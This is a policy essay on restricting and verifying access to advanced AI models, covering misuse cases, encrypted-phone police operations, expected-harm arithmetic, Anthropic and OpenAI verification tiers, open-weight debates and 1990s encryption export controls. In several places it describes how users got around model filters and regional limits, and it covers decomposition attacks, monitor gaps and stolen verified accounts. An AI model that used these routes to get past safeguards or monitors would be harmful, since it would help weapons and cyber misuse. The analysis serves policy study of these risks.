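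A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave limited help, mainly clerical assistance with data analysis and planning. If that is right, the researcher lost enough capability to the restriction that they do not count towards r.

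Filters did little in the other three cases. A customer of a relay service used Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model, to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application focused on weakening the virus, and the filter didn't block it. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, and the filter largely didn't interfere. Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known biological weapons, not to assess research on new compounds. The company banned both researchers in May for evading its regional limits. It concludes from these cases that a filter alone can't separate good from bad purposes in advanced biology, and that providers also need to know who the user is.

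A ban may come after the user has got what they needed. Anthropic also closed the accounts of a group in northern Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The company's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. By the time of the ban, it had also built simulation tools that work without Claude.

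Anthropic detected all of these cases, so they don't show what fraction it missed. The chikungunya platform had hidden its customers' requests by using a service that retains no data, which removes much of the advantage of a hosted model. Anthropic sells hosted models and has an interest in showing that it can police them, although it also admitted that the operator returned within days.

Watching users also burdens careful ones. A provider has to keep their requests for some time and sometimes read them, which may deter a hospital or a law firm and so raise e, the exit rate. Restrictions on whole regions burden careful users more. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

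### When evaders gather in one place

When many people avoid a restriction by moving to the same service, that service becomes a good target for the police. A worse mix of users can then be useful, because investigators who get inside a service used mostly by criminals find more crime for each message they read and intrude on fewer innocent people. Police operations against encrypted phones show how much investigators can gain.

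EncroChat phones cost about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for a six-month subscription. The French gendarmerie began investigating the company in 2017, after repeatedly finding its phones during operations against organised crime. Investigators discovered that it used servers in France and eventually installed a device that gave them access to the messages. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports that investigators analysed more than 115 million conversations among an estimated 60,000 or more users. The service was gone by the end of 2020, and by June 2023 the operation had led to 6,558 arrests, 197 of them of "High Value Targets".

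Many EncroChat users moved to a rival, Sky ECC, which the police also penetrated. According to Eurojust, about 170,000 people used Sky ECC, and by mid-February 2021 the authorities could monitor roughly 70,000 of them. Police made many arrests on 9 March.

The FBI went further and ran its own phone company. After it dismantled a supplier called Phantom Secure in 2018, it offered criminals a replacement, ANOM, which secretly sent investigators a copy of every message. Distributors who didn't know about the FBI's role sold more than 12,000 devices to over 300 criminal groups. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, published when the operation ended in June 2021, reports that demand rose after the EncroChat takedown and then "grew exponentially" after the takedown of Sky ECC's parent company. Agents collected more than 27 million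 messages. Police had made 800 arrests by the end of the operation, over 500 of them in the final two days. By February 2025 the total was about 1,200, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*.

Both operations led to roughly one arrest for every nine or ten users or devices, although some of the people arrested may not have used the phones. That is a very high yield for surveillance on this scale. But the cases support access restrictions less than they seem to, because no restriction had driven the criminals to these phones. Ordinary encrypted messaging apps were legal and free. Police Chief Magazine's *Digital Shadows* explains that leading drug traffickers paid much more for special handsets that investigators could not open with their usual techniques. A series of police raids then drove the traffickers from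 one supplier to the next.

The raids also scattered the users, which made each successful raid harder to repeat on the same scale. Eurojust's *International operation takes down another encrypted messaging service used by criminals* describes a more fragmented market, in which criminals have turned to less established or custom-built tools. Police Chief Magazine adds that a significant number of the specialised services are still active.

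A relay service for AI models, like EncroChat, passes many people's traffic through one operator. Anthropic followed up a single blocked grant application and found a platform with dozens of researchers among its customers. However, relays also attract people who want a cheaper subscription or live in an unsupported country. Hostile users may be a small minority of a relay's customers, so reading everyone's requests would expose many harmless people. When someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine, there is no operator or server for the police to infiltrate.

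This argument for restrictions also conflicts with the practice of banning hostile users as soon as a provider finds them. ANOM was valuable because the FBI let suspects keep talking, and the police used what they learned to prevent more than 150 threats to life. A provider that immediately closes an account stops the misuse but may lose track of the user. If it keeps watching, its model may help that user in the meantime.

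### Small reductions in severe harm

Anderljung and Hazell argue for restricting toxin-design models partly because the harm could be so severe. They cite researchers who used a drug-discovery model to find more than 40,000 potential toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and spread such a toxin, but it could do much more damage than a fraudulent email.

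Suppose 100,000 careful users each get $2,000 of benefit a year from a model's advanced biology features. A restriction cuts off 30 percent of them, which costs $60 million a year. Ninety percent of hostile users keep equivalent capability, so if expected harm is proportional to their number, it falls by 10 percent. The restriction is poorly targeted, since it raises the number of hostile users per careful user by 29 percent (0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29).

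| Invented case | Expected harm per year before | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud costing $100 million a year | $100 million | $10 million | $60 million | −$50 million |
| A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack | $1 billion | $100 million | $60 million | +$40 million |
| The same chance, but losing careful users makes an attack 5% more damaging | $1 billion | $55 million | $60 million | −$5 million |

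The same restriction is wasteful against fraud but worthwhile against a rare catastrophe, even though it stops only one hostile user in ten. This result depends heavily on the assumed probability of an attack. If that probability is below 6 in 10,000 per year, the restriction costs more than it saves. Nobody knows the real probability, and a person can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough loss.

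The last case in the table also counts the protection lost when careful users, such as vaccine developers, lose access. Greater severity then increases both the harm the restriction prevents and the harm it causes. In this example, the restriction increases expected harm if losing careful users makes an attack more than about 11 percent worse (0.9 × 1.11 is about 1). Above that threshold, a larger potential catastrophe strengthens the case against the restriction.

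The argument from severity is strongest where defenders gain little from the restricted capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks biology may be such a field. In July 2026, he wrote that sufficiently capable models might quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. A vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution, and better access to a model speeds up only some of these steps. But a defender who finds a software flaw can sometimes fix it the same day, so a restriction that makes sense for biology could do harm in cybersecurity.

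Waiting for proof is also dangerous, because developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause them. The DeepMind researchers call this an "evidence dilemma". Developers therefore have reason to act on estimates, but the quality of those estimates matters more.

### Narrowing the unrestricted routes

All of these arguments weaken if hostile users can switch to an equally good unrestricted model. Supporters of restrictions reply that hosted models should keep their barriers and that unrestricted models should be harder to get.

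Amodei's July statement followed reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He opposes the ban because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would take the models away from law-abiding firms but not from hostile users, which makes it a clear case of a restriction that raises e and leaves r unchanged.

Anthropic instead wants governments to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop smuggling, among other things. Amodei's main purpose is to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military superiority or using AI for repression. These controls would affect private misuse indirectly, because developers beyond the reach of US law would train fewer powerful models.

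Anthropic also wants action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei believes this can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier at much lower cost. Companies struggle to stop it themselves. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Anthropic admits it often can't identify the accounts involved, many of them fake, until much of the copying is done.

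The remaining measure is mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) had already proposed that leading developers bring in external evaluators, disclose the results and be accountable to the government. It also called for public investment to make biological and cyber attacks harder. Of the three measures in the July statement, only testing applies directly to the release of weights, but it would limit access through released weights only if a bad result could delay or prevent a release.

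Some counter-terrorism specialists also propose that developers try to remove the safeguards from their own open-weight models before publishing the weights, and report the results. If the safeguards were easy to remove and the model was highly capable, the developer might have to release it under controls or not at all. These specialists value open-weight models and do not want a general ban.

A developer whose model failed such a test would have few reliable remedies. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful knowledge, but that training the model on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Removing dangerous material from the training data seems harder to undo, at least for complex tasks such as helping with weapons. But finding all such material in a huge dataset is difficult, and a filter may remove information that legitimate researchers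 need.

The counter-terrorism specialists also want to place duties on companies between developers and users, including sites that distribute models and firms that host them. A hosting firm, for example, would investigate customers who run safety-stripped models at scale. A model as large as Kimi K3 needs so many processors that most hostile users would have to rent them from a company that can ask questions. These checks would not affect small models that run on a laptop, and a host in a permissive country could ignore them.

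### The case against limiting open releases

On 24 July 2026, three days before Amodei's statement, a large group of technology companies set out the opposing position in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include Google, OpenAI and many firms that build on open-weight models. Willison (2026) describes Anthropic as "notably absent".

The companies concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think a ban is the wrong response. Like Delangue, whose company signed the letter, they argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Closed models can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and if everyone depends on a few of them, one breach can affect many people. With open weights, a broad community can look for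 flaws and develop safeguards.

Amodei agrees that open-weight models widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants each model tested to find out. The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for fraud, where a company can correct its policy after the first losses, but it works badly for a pandemic, and no one can recall a model's weights once they are public.

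Both sides have money at stake. The Next Web points out that the White House has accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, so Anthropic has a direct commercial grievance against the developer of a leading open-weight model. It also notes that in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models, the company argued that restrictions punish defenders and not adversaries. The signatories of the industry letter include companies that sell chips or rent out computing power, which profit when customers run open-weight models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not keep sophisticated actors from advanced capabilities.

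The most practical objection is that foreign developers will publish their weights anyway. The industry letter warns that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise argues that US rules penalising open-weight systems would cede leadership in open models to other countries. If an American company withheld a model and a Chinese company published one just as good, hostile users would be unaffected, but careful users who preferred an American model, or whose employers forbade Chinese ones, would be worse off.

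Amodei replies that testing has to be global, so China would need to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible because biological weapons threaten China too. This argument is plausible for pandemics, which cross borders, but weaker for cyberattacks, which a government can aim at its rivals. Cooperation would also depend on future diplomacy, while the open-weight models are already available. In the meantime, chip controls could slow foreign developers, and a delay of even a few months would give defenders time to repair software or improve their defences before the same capability became public.

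The objection is therefore strongest when hostile users can already download an equally capable foreign model. It is much weaker when the American model would be well ahead of all others, because withholding its weights would deny those users capabilities they could not get elsewhere, at least until a foreign developer caught up.

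## The view that users should be verified and given different permissions

A uniform limit treats careful and hostile users alike because the provider can't tell them apart. Supporters of verified access want providers to check who their users are and set different limits for different people. If this works, e falls because careful users keep their access, and r falls because the provider can be stricter with everybody else.

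*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking a model which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, and so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that antibodies don't recognise it. Both can word the question identically, and anyone can invent an innocent reason for asking. A university post or a biosafety certificate is harder to fake, although people do forge identity documents.

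### From application to revocation

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the limits on security work for approved customers. An administrator applies for the whole organisation and describes what its security team does. To prove their identity, individuals go through the company's usual ID check, while organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For more dangerous permissions, applicants also have to prove a professional role, for example with a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw.

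The provider then assigns a permission tier, which might let a customer analyse malware but not attack a live system. A classifier, usually a smaller model that sorts text by topic, compares each request with the customer's tier. Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also warns approved users that the classifier will still block some legitimate work.

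The next step is logging, because someone can pass a check honestly and later change their mind or lose their password. Anthropic normally requires members of the programme to let it retain their data. Approvals also need updating as staff leave and companies change. OpenAI's terms for its own cybersecurity programme require customers to report any change to the information in their application, and the company can demand new documents before letting them continue. Both companies can revoke access. A customer who breaks OpenAI's terms must also cover the cost of any resulting third-party claims, without the usual cap on liability.

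Revoking access is a much stronger threat when the provider knows who the user is. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, which dates from the time of GPT-4, considers a hypothetical biology model that people can use only after submitting identification such as a passport. Suppose building a weapon takes 100 questions and monitoring has a 5 percent chance of catching each one. The chance of asking all 100 without being caught is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. An anonymous user who was caught could open a new account and continue, but a verified user faces a permanent ban and a police investigation.

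In practice the questions are not independent, because someone who finds wording that fools the monitor can use it again. The monitoring also affects honest people. In Redwood Research's example, staff read the most suspicious 0.1 percent of questions. If an honest researcher asked 1,000 questions, and they were as likely as anyone's to be in that group, there would be a 63 percent chance that a stranger would read at least one.

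Redwood Research thought identity checks would be harder to apply to cybercrime, because the ordinary model would be able to hack and the checks might have to cover every customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since compromised by leaving everyday programming open and checking only the people who want the restricted functions.

### The screening condition

A check separates the two groups only if it deters hostile users without deterring careful ones. For careful users, the chance of approval multiplied by the value of access has to be greater than the burden of applying, while for hostile users it has to be smaller. That burden includes time, fees, lost privacy and, for hostile users, the risk of punishment.

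A tedious form doesn't separate careful users from hostile ones by itself, since it takes everyone about the same time and a criminal may expect to gain more from access than a volunteer does. A check works better if it requires something that careful users already have and hostile users would have to fake or obtain. An established testing company can send a link to its accreditation in a minute, while an impostor would have to earn one, steal one or recruit someone who has one. Attaching a real name to each request also makes misuse riskier for hostile users, provided that the police can reach them. Wybitul estimates that a commercial ID check costs under $2, which is too little to deter anyone, but expects the resulting record to deter some misuse.

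A slow verification process, or one open only to institutions, can reverse the result. Suppose the invented service from earlier, with 9,900 careful and 100 hostile users, puts its most powerful functions behind a verification check. For simplicity, everyone who applies is approved, and no other model is as good.

| Invented users | Number | Value of access | Cost of a quick check | Cost of a slow, institution-only process |
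|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of large institutions | 3,000 | $5,000 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Independents and small firms | 6,900 | $1,000 | $100 | $1,500 |
| Hostile opportunists | 60 | $500 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Organised hostile users | 40 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 |

With the quick check, every careful user applies and the opportunists give up. The 40 organised hostile users remain, and the hostile share falls from 1.00 to 0.40 percent. The slow process also drives out the independents, who would have to find an institution to sponsor them or set one up. The organised users stay because they can register a company and wait. They then make up 40 of 3,040 users, or 1.32 percent, which is a higher hostile share than with no check.

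Suppose again that careful users halve the harm when all of them are active. Harm then falls from 50 units to 20 with the quick check and to 34 with the slow one. The slow check's extra hurdles stop only careful users, who lose access worth $6.9 million. If the organised users could get an equally good model elsewhere, neither check would reduce the harm they do.

Delay also reduces the value of access. Someone investigating a break-in gains little from an approval that arrives two weeks later, so a team in Hugging Face's position would have needed approval before the attack.

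### Matching credentials to topics

Wybitul proposes that specialists divide a field into small pieces of knowledge and give each a risk rating. In pathogen biology, basic facts would stay open to everyone. Instructions for the gene-editing tool CRISPR might require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. If the system classified an answer as restricted with high confidence, it would refuse and name the credential the user needed. In borderline cases, it could answer but keep a more detailed log.

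Wybitul's scheme would make it harder to split a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions, which is called a decomposition attack. A filter that blocks a question about hiding a virus from the immune system may let through ten smaller questions whose answers together give the same information. Under the scheme, users would need a credential for the smaller questions too. But some dangerous projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs.

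The system also has to recognise restricted content. A provider could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but might need dozens of them. It could instead adapt the filters it already uses, but these are often less capable than the model they monitor, which leaves gaps for attackers. Wybitul suggests storing each restricted subject in its own module inside the model. Anyone who kept the module switched off to avoid detection would lose the knowledge in it. Nobody had tested this when Wybitul proposed it.

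The effect of verification on careful users depends on whether it expands access or restricts it. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, careful users lose nothing, and some gain access. If it asks for them where it used to answer freely, careful users have to do extra work to keep the access they had. Wybitul accepts this distinction but thinks the burden in pathogen biology is small. Wybitul's deliberately broad search of topic names found a possible link to pathogens in only 0.85 percent of a million sampled conversations on Anthropic's free and Pro plans.

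That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses. A virologist might run into the check every day. The relevant exit rate is the rate among people who work in the restricted field, which could be high even if the check affects fewer than one conversation in a hundred.

### Matching access to defenders

A framework for "differential access" in cybersecurity, published in June 2025, puts more weight on who most needs a capability. A developer first rates its model's skill from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state). It then judges how securely each group of defenders could handle the model and how many other people depend on that group. The developer would promote weak models to everyone, manage access to stronger ones in tiers, and give only a select few access to the most dangerous.

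One example has three tiers. Makers of operating systems and major security products could use a model to automate plainly malicious operations. Smaller security vendors and researchers could use it to write a demonstration exploit (a program that proves a flaw is real), but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would get the usual safeguards. The framework also includes four schemes for particular problems.

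| Scheme | Who gets help | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Companies that make security products for the energy sector | Many companies get early access and public facilities for testing | Energy operators often lack AI staff and face heavy regulation, so access alone may achieve little |
| Authorisation for researchers | Possibly tens of thousands of independent hackers and academics | Checked users can request demonstration exploits | Developers may fear liability unless governments protect them |
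| Rapid response force | A small group of large software and security companies | Members search for flaws in their products before release | Established companies may gain an unfair advantage |
| Testing as a service | Organisations that never use the model directly | The model's owner attacks their systems and reports the weaknesses | The owner needs access to sensitive systems, and the price may exclude those who need it most |

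Large companies are quicker to vet, and fixing a flaw in a product with a billion users protects all of them. But concentrating on these companies increases the "offensive overhang" for everyone else. The framework doesn't determine where the cutoff should be, because that would require more detailed estimates of who might attack whom, and how.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber most resembles the authorisation of individual researchers. OpenAI launched the scheme early in 2026. According to SecurityBrief US, it began expanding access in April from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which was then giving its strongest model to only about 40 organisations.

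OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how permissions change a model's responses. When a user asked for a demonstration exploit for a published software flaw, the standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool for finding vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model built the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group with stronger verification, carried out the attack on a test machine.

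OpenAI says that it trained the Cyber version mainly to refuse less and did not mean it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. Approved users therefore gain permission more than ability. Identity checks establish who is asking, but not whether they have the right to attack a particular address. OpenAI acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

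The programme is now called Daybreak Access and, according to OpenAI, has tiers named Blue and Red. Organisations, governments and individuals aged 18 or over can apply, but OpenAI says approval is not automatic.

OpenAI's biology programmes are narrower. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is only for organisations, which must show that the work fits their mission, confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff, and report any suspected breach within 24 hours. In return, they can use OpenAI's mainstream models for legitimate biological work.

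GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of models for more specialised research. When it launched in April, only qualified customers in the United States could use it (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). By June, it was open to eligible organisations worldwide (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday work and a Research tier for frontier biology, which requires further review. It gives no target for how long approval takes. After approval, an owner or administrator must accept the terms and activate the model before anyone can use it.

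### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic started with a much shorter list. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which resembles the rapid response force. The project had nearly 50 partners at launch, and Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare companies among the newcomers.

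On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes some security and biology requests to an older model. Anthropic offered existing Mythos users Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic has kept this division. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted users can get Mythos.

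Security teams can now apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
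| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids | 25 | None |

Anthropic says that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand, and that it reviews every Specialized application with the US government. While they wait, applicants for either tier can use a lower tier if they qualify for it. Outsiders can use these targets to help estimate the burden of applying, but they can't calculate e without the numbers of applicants and approvals.

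Users' experiences of applying for approval vary. AppSec Santa (2026), a newsletter on software security, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that Anthropic's form sent them to Cursor to apply, but Cursor offered no way to do so. The reply was that Enterprise teams would get the option first. Anthropic's October rules do cover customers of other companies' platforms.

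Biologists got access later. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said in August that Fable would keep blocking professional biology questions. Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a Mythos programme for life scientists, which it was setting up with the US government. Anthropic now takes applications through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Government access before release

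The US government has sought access to new models before anyone else outside the developer. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice. There are no published results to judge the system by, and The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework works.

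The framework gives one kind of user, the government, a period of exclusive access. Officials could use the time to test a model's safeguards or to warn the owners of vulnerable systems. They could also use it to find flaws to exploit for spying, and the public cannot tell which they are doing.

The government has also taken access away from people whom a company had already approved. The June order blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only for foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The suspension also cut off the defenders in Project Glasswing.

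### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic limited access to Mythos to give defenders a head start, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later. But Fable 5 came with limits on hacking, so defenders may keep their head start until someone defeats those limits or publishes a model of similar ability without them.

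The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models. If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November 2026.

Defenders also have to use their head start well. Particle News' *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, restricts access to Claude Mythos cyber model* reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws by the time of its announcement, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Finding a flaw protects nobody until a developer repairs it and users install the repair, which can take months. A published repair can also show attackers where to look on machines that haven't installed it. A head start is therefore most useful for cloud services, which their operators can update at once, and least useful for old equipment in hospitals and factories.

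### Small firms, independents and poorer countries

Access programmes favour organisations that can already prove their standing. Anthropic lets a small testing firm without an accreditation apply for Red Team Access, but the firm must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. A new company can't meet these conditions however skilled its founders are, and a tester who works alone can't apply for that tier. Those excluded may give up, or may turn to an open-weight model or a resold account.

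In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects the problem to spread well beyond security, because companies have too few chips to serve everyone and want to stop rivals from copying their models, and because the US government may use access as leverage in unrelated disputes. Leicht predicts that American agencies and selected American companies will get each new model first, followed by firms that pass strict checks. Start-ups and most other countries would get only limited products until the next generation arrived.

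The current rules provide some evidence for this. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind accepts only labs at US universities, so a comparable lab in Kenya would need its institution to hold a business agreement. Wybitul notes that a certificate that a provider requires may not exist in every country, and suggests that staff review such applicants by hand until local authorities can offer an equivalent. However, Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing covered more than fifteen countries, and individuals can apply for Defense Access with a passport.

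Providers can also share the results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos in the background and give the customer only a defined output, such as a suggested repair, so the customer can't ask the model for an exploit. One such tool, Claude Security, scans code for any company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes a similar programme that lets security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products.

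This works well for a water company that wants its software repaired and has no one to operate a model. It doesn't help an independent researcher who wants to try a new method that no product offers. It also leaves some risk, because someone could submit open-source code that other people depend on, and a suggested repair would reveal where the flaw is. Anthropic describes this risk as much lower than with direct access.

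Funding can help some of the people who are left out. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits, for groups that secure open-source software. It also runs a $15 million programme for state and local governments, but StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* notes that this uses publicly available models and is separate from Glasswing. County governments therefore get more help than before but still can't use the model that Microsoft has.

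Leicht's remedies address the causes of scarcity. Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics would make restrictions less necessary, and more data centres would let companies serve more people. Allied countries could offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. That could work for Norway or Canada, but poor countries with unreliable electricity have less to offer.

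### Stolen credentials and insiders

Verified users are attractive targets for account thieves because their accounts give access to a more permissive version of the model than ordinary accounts do. The risk grows as providers approve more users. If thieves take over one approved account in a thousand each year, a programme with 200 accounts has an 18 percent chance of at least one theft in a year, while a programme with 10,000 would have about ten on average.

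Limiting Mythos to a small initial group didn't stop unauthorised users from gaining access to it, according to a headline in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*.

Providers have responded with stricter account security. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins. For Red Team Access, organisations must also use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff. These measures limit what a thief can do, but they don't stop a trusted employee who decides to misuse the model. They can also exclude more small defenders, because a three-person firm may have to buy controls that a bank probably already has.

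### Surveillance

Verification connects a real name to everything a person asks. A security team's questions may describe weaknesses in its own network or contain a client's secrets, so a leak of the provider's logs could help the attackers the programme is meant to stop. The users who are put off by this requirement may be the most careful ones.

Wybitul recommends tools that summarise how people use a model without exposing individual conversations. Anthropic normally requires 30 days of data retention for its Mythos-class models. It is developing a system that would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure, but the system isn't yet generally available. Until it is, only customers with an existing exemption can avoid retention.

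Competition may weaken monitoring, since customers who value privacy will prefer the provider that keeps the fewest records. A provider that keeps fewer records to compete attracts careful users with secrets to protect, but also hostile users who want to avoid detection.

### Who chooses the defenders

Axios describes the AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because advantage now depends on access to models as well as on talent and data. If one security vendor gets a better model six months before its rival, customers may switch to it for reasons that have little to do with the quality of either company.

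The providers also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which competes with products from other security companies. Those companies need Anthropic's approval before they can build Mythos into their products. As of October, Anthropic wasn't accepting applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. This limit has a safety reason, but it also protects Anthropic's business.

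Published criteria leave less room for favouritism, and Anthropic's are fairly specific. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the second application, and it can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. An outside body could hear appeals or set common standards. If it issued a credential that every provider accepted, a small firm would need to be verified only once. But a single authority could also shut someone out of every model at once, and a government that controlled it would have the leverage that Leicht fears.

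## What the cryptography export controls did

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the United States tried to slow the spread of strong encryption abroad by limiting what its companies could export, and in 2000 it dropped most of those limits. The immediate effects of the controls are now documented, as is some damage that surfaced fifteen years later.

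American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments, terrorists and criminals. The agencies saw these targets as the hostile users, although many of the foreign officials whose messages they read had done nothing hostile. The careful users were companies, banks and private people who wanted to protect their messages from thieves and spies.

### Encryption as a munition

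Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Of the 16 committee members who wrote the report, 13 had clearance to see secret evidence. The government put encryption on the US Munitions List, along with weapons, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department.

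Officials then loosened the rules in stages. By 1990 they had moved products that only check a user's identity or detect tampering to the more lenient Commerce Department. In 1992 they agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, that ordinary software for keeping messages secret could leave the munitions list if it used one of two approved ciphers with a 40-bit key. The committee found no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

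Meanwhile, strong encryption had become available for free. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program for encrypting email. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, where people abroad could copy it. Zimmermann defended the program with a line that sums up the argument about adverse selection: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy." By 1993 he was under criminal investigation for possible breaches of the export rules. The Justice Department closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging him.

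According to the National Research Council, officials cared less about whether a determined person could get strong encryption than about whether everybody would have it. In their view, two copies of a good encryption program overseas were no threat to national security, but 20 million copies might be. This concern would explain the investigation, which looked pointless to many people because the program was already abroad.

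### What 40 bits could withstand

Someone without the key can decrypt a message by trying every possible key until one works. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. On average, the search succeeds halfway through, which at a million keys a second takes 2³⁹ ÷ 10⁶ seconds, or about 6 days. A 56-bit key, the length used in the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES), has 16 more bits, so the search takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as long.

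| Key length | Possible keys | Average search at a million keys a second | Average search at 90 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 6 days | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 1,100 years | 5 days |
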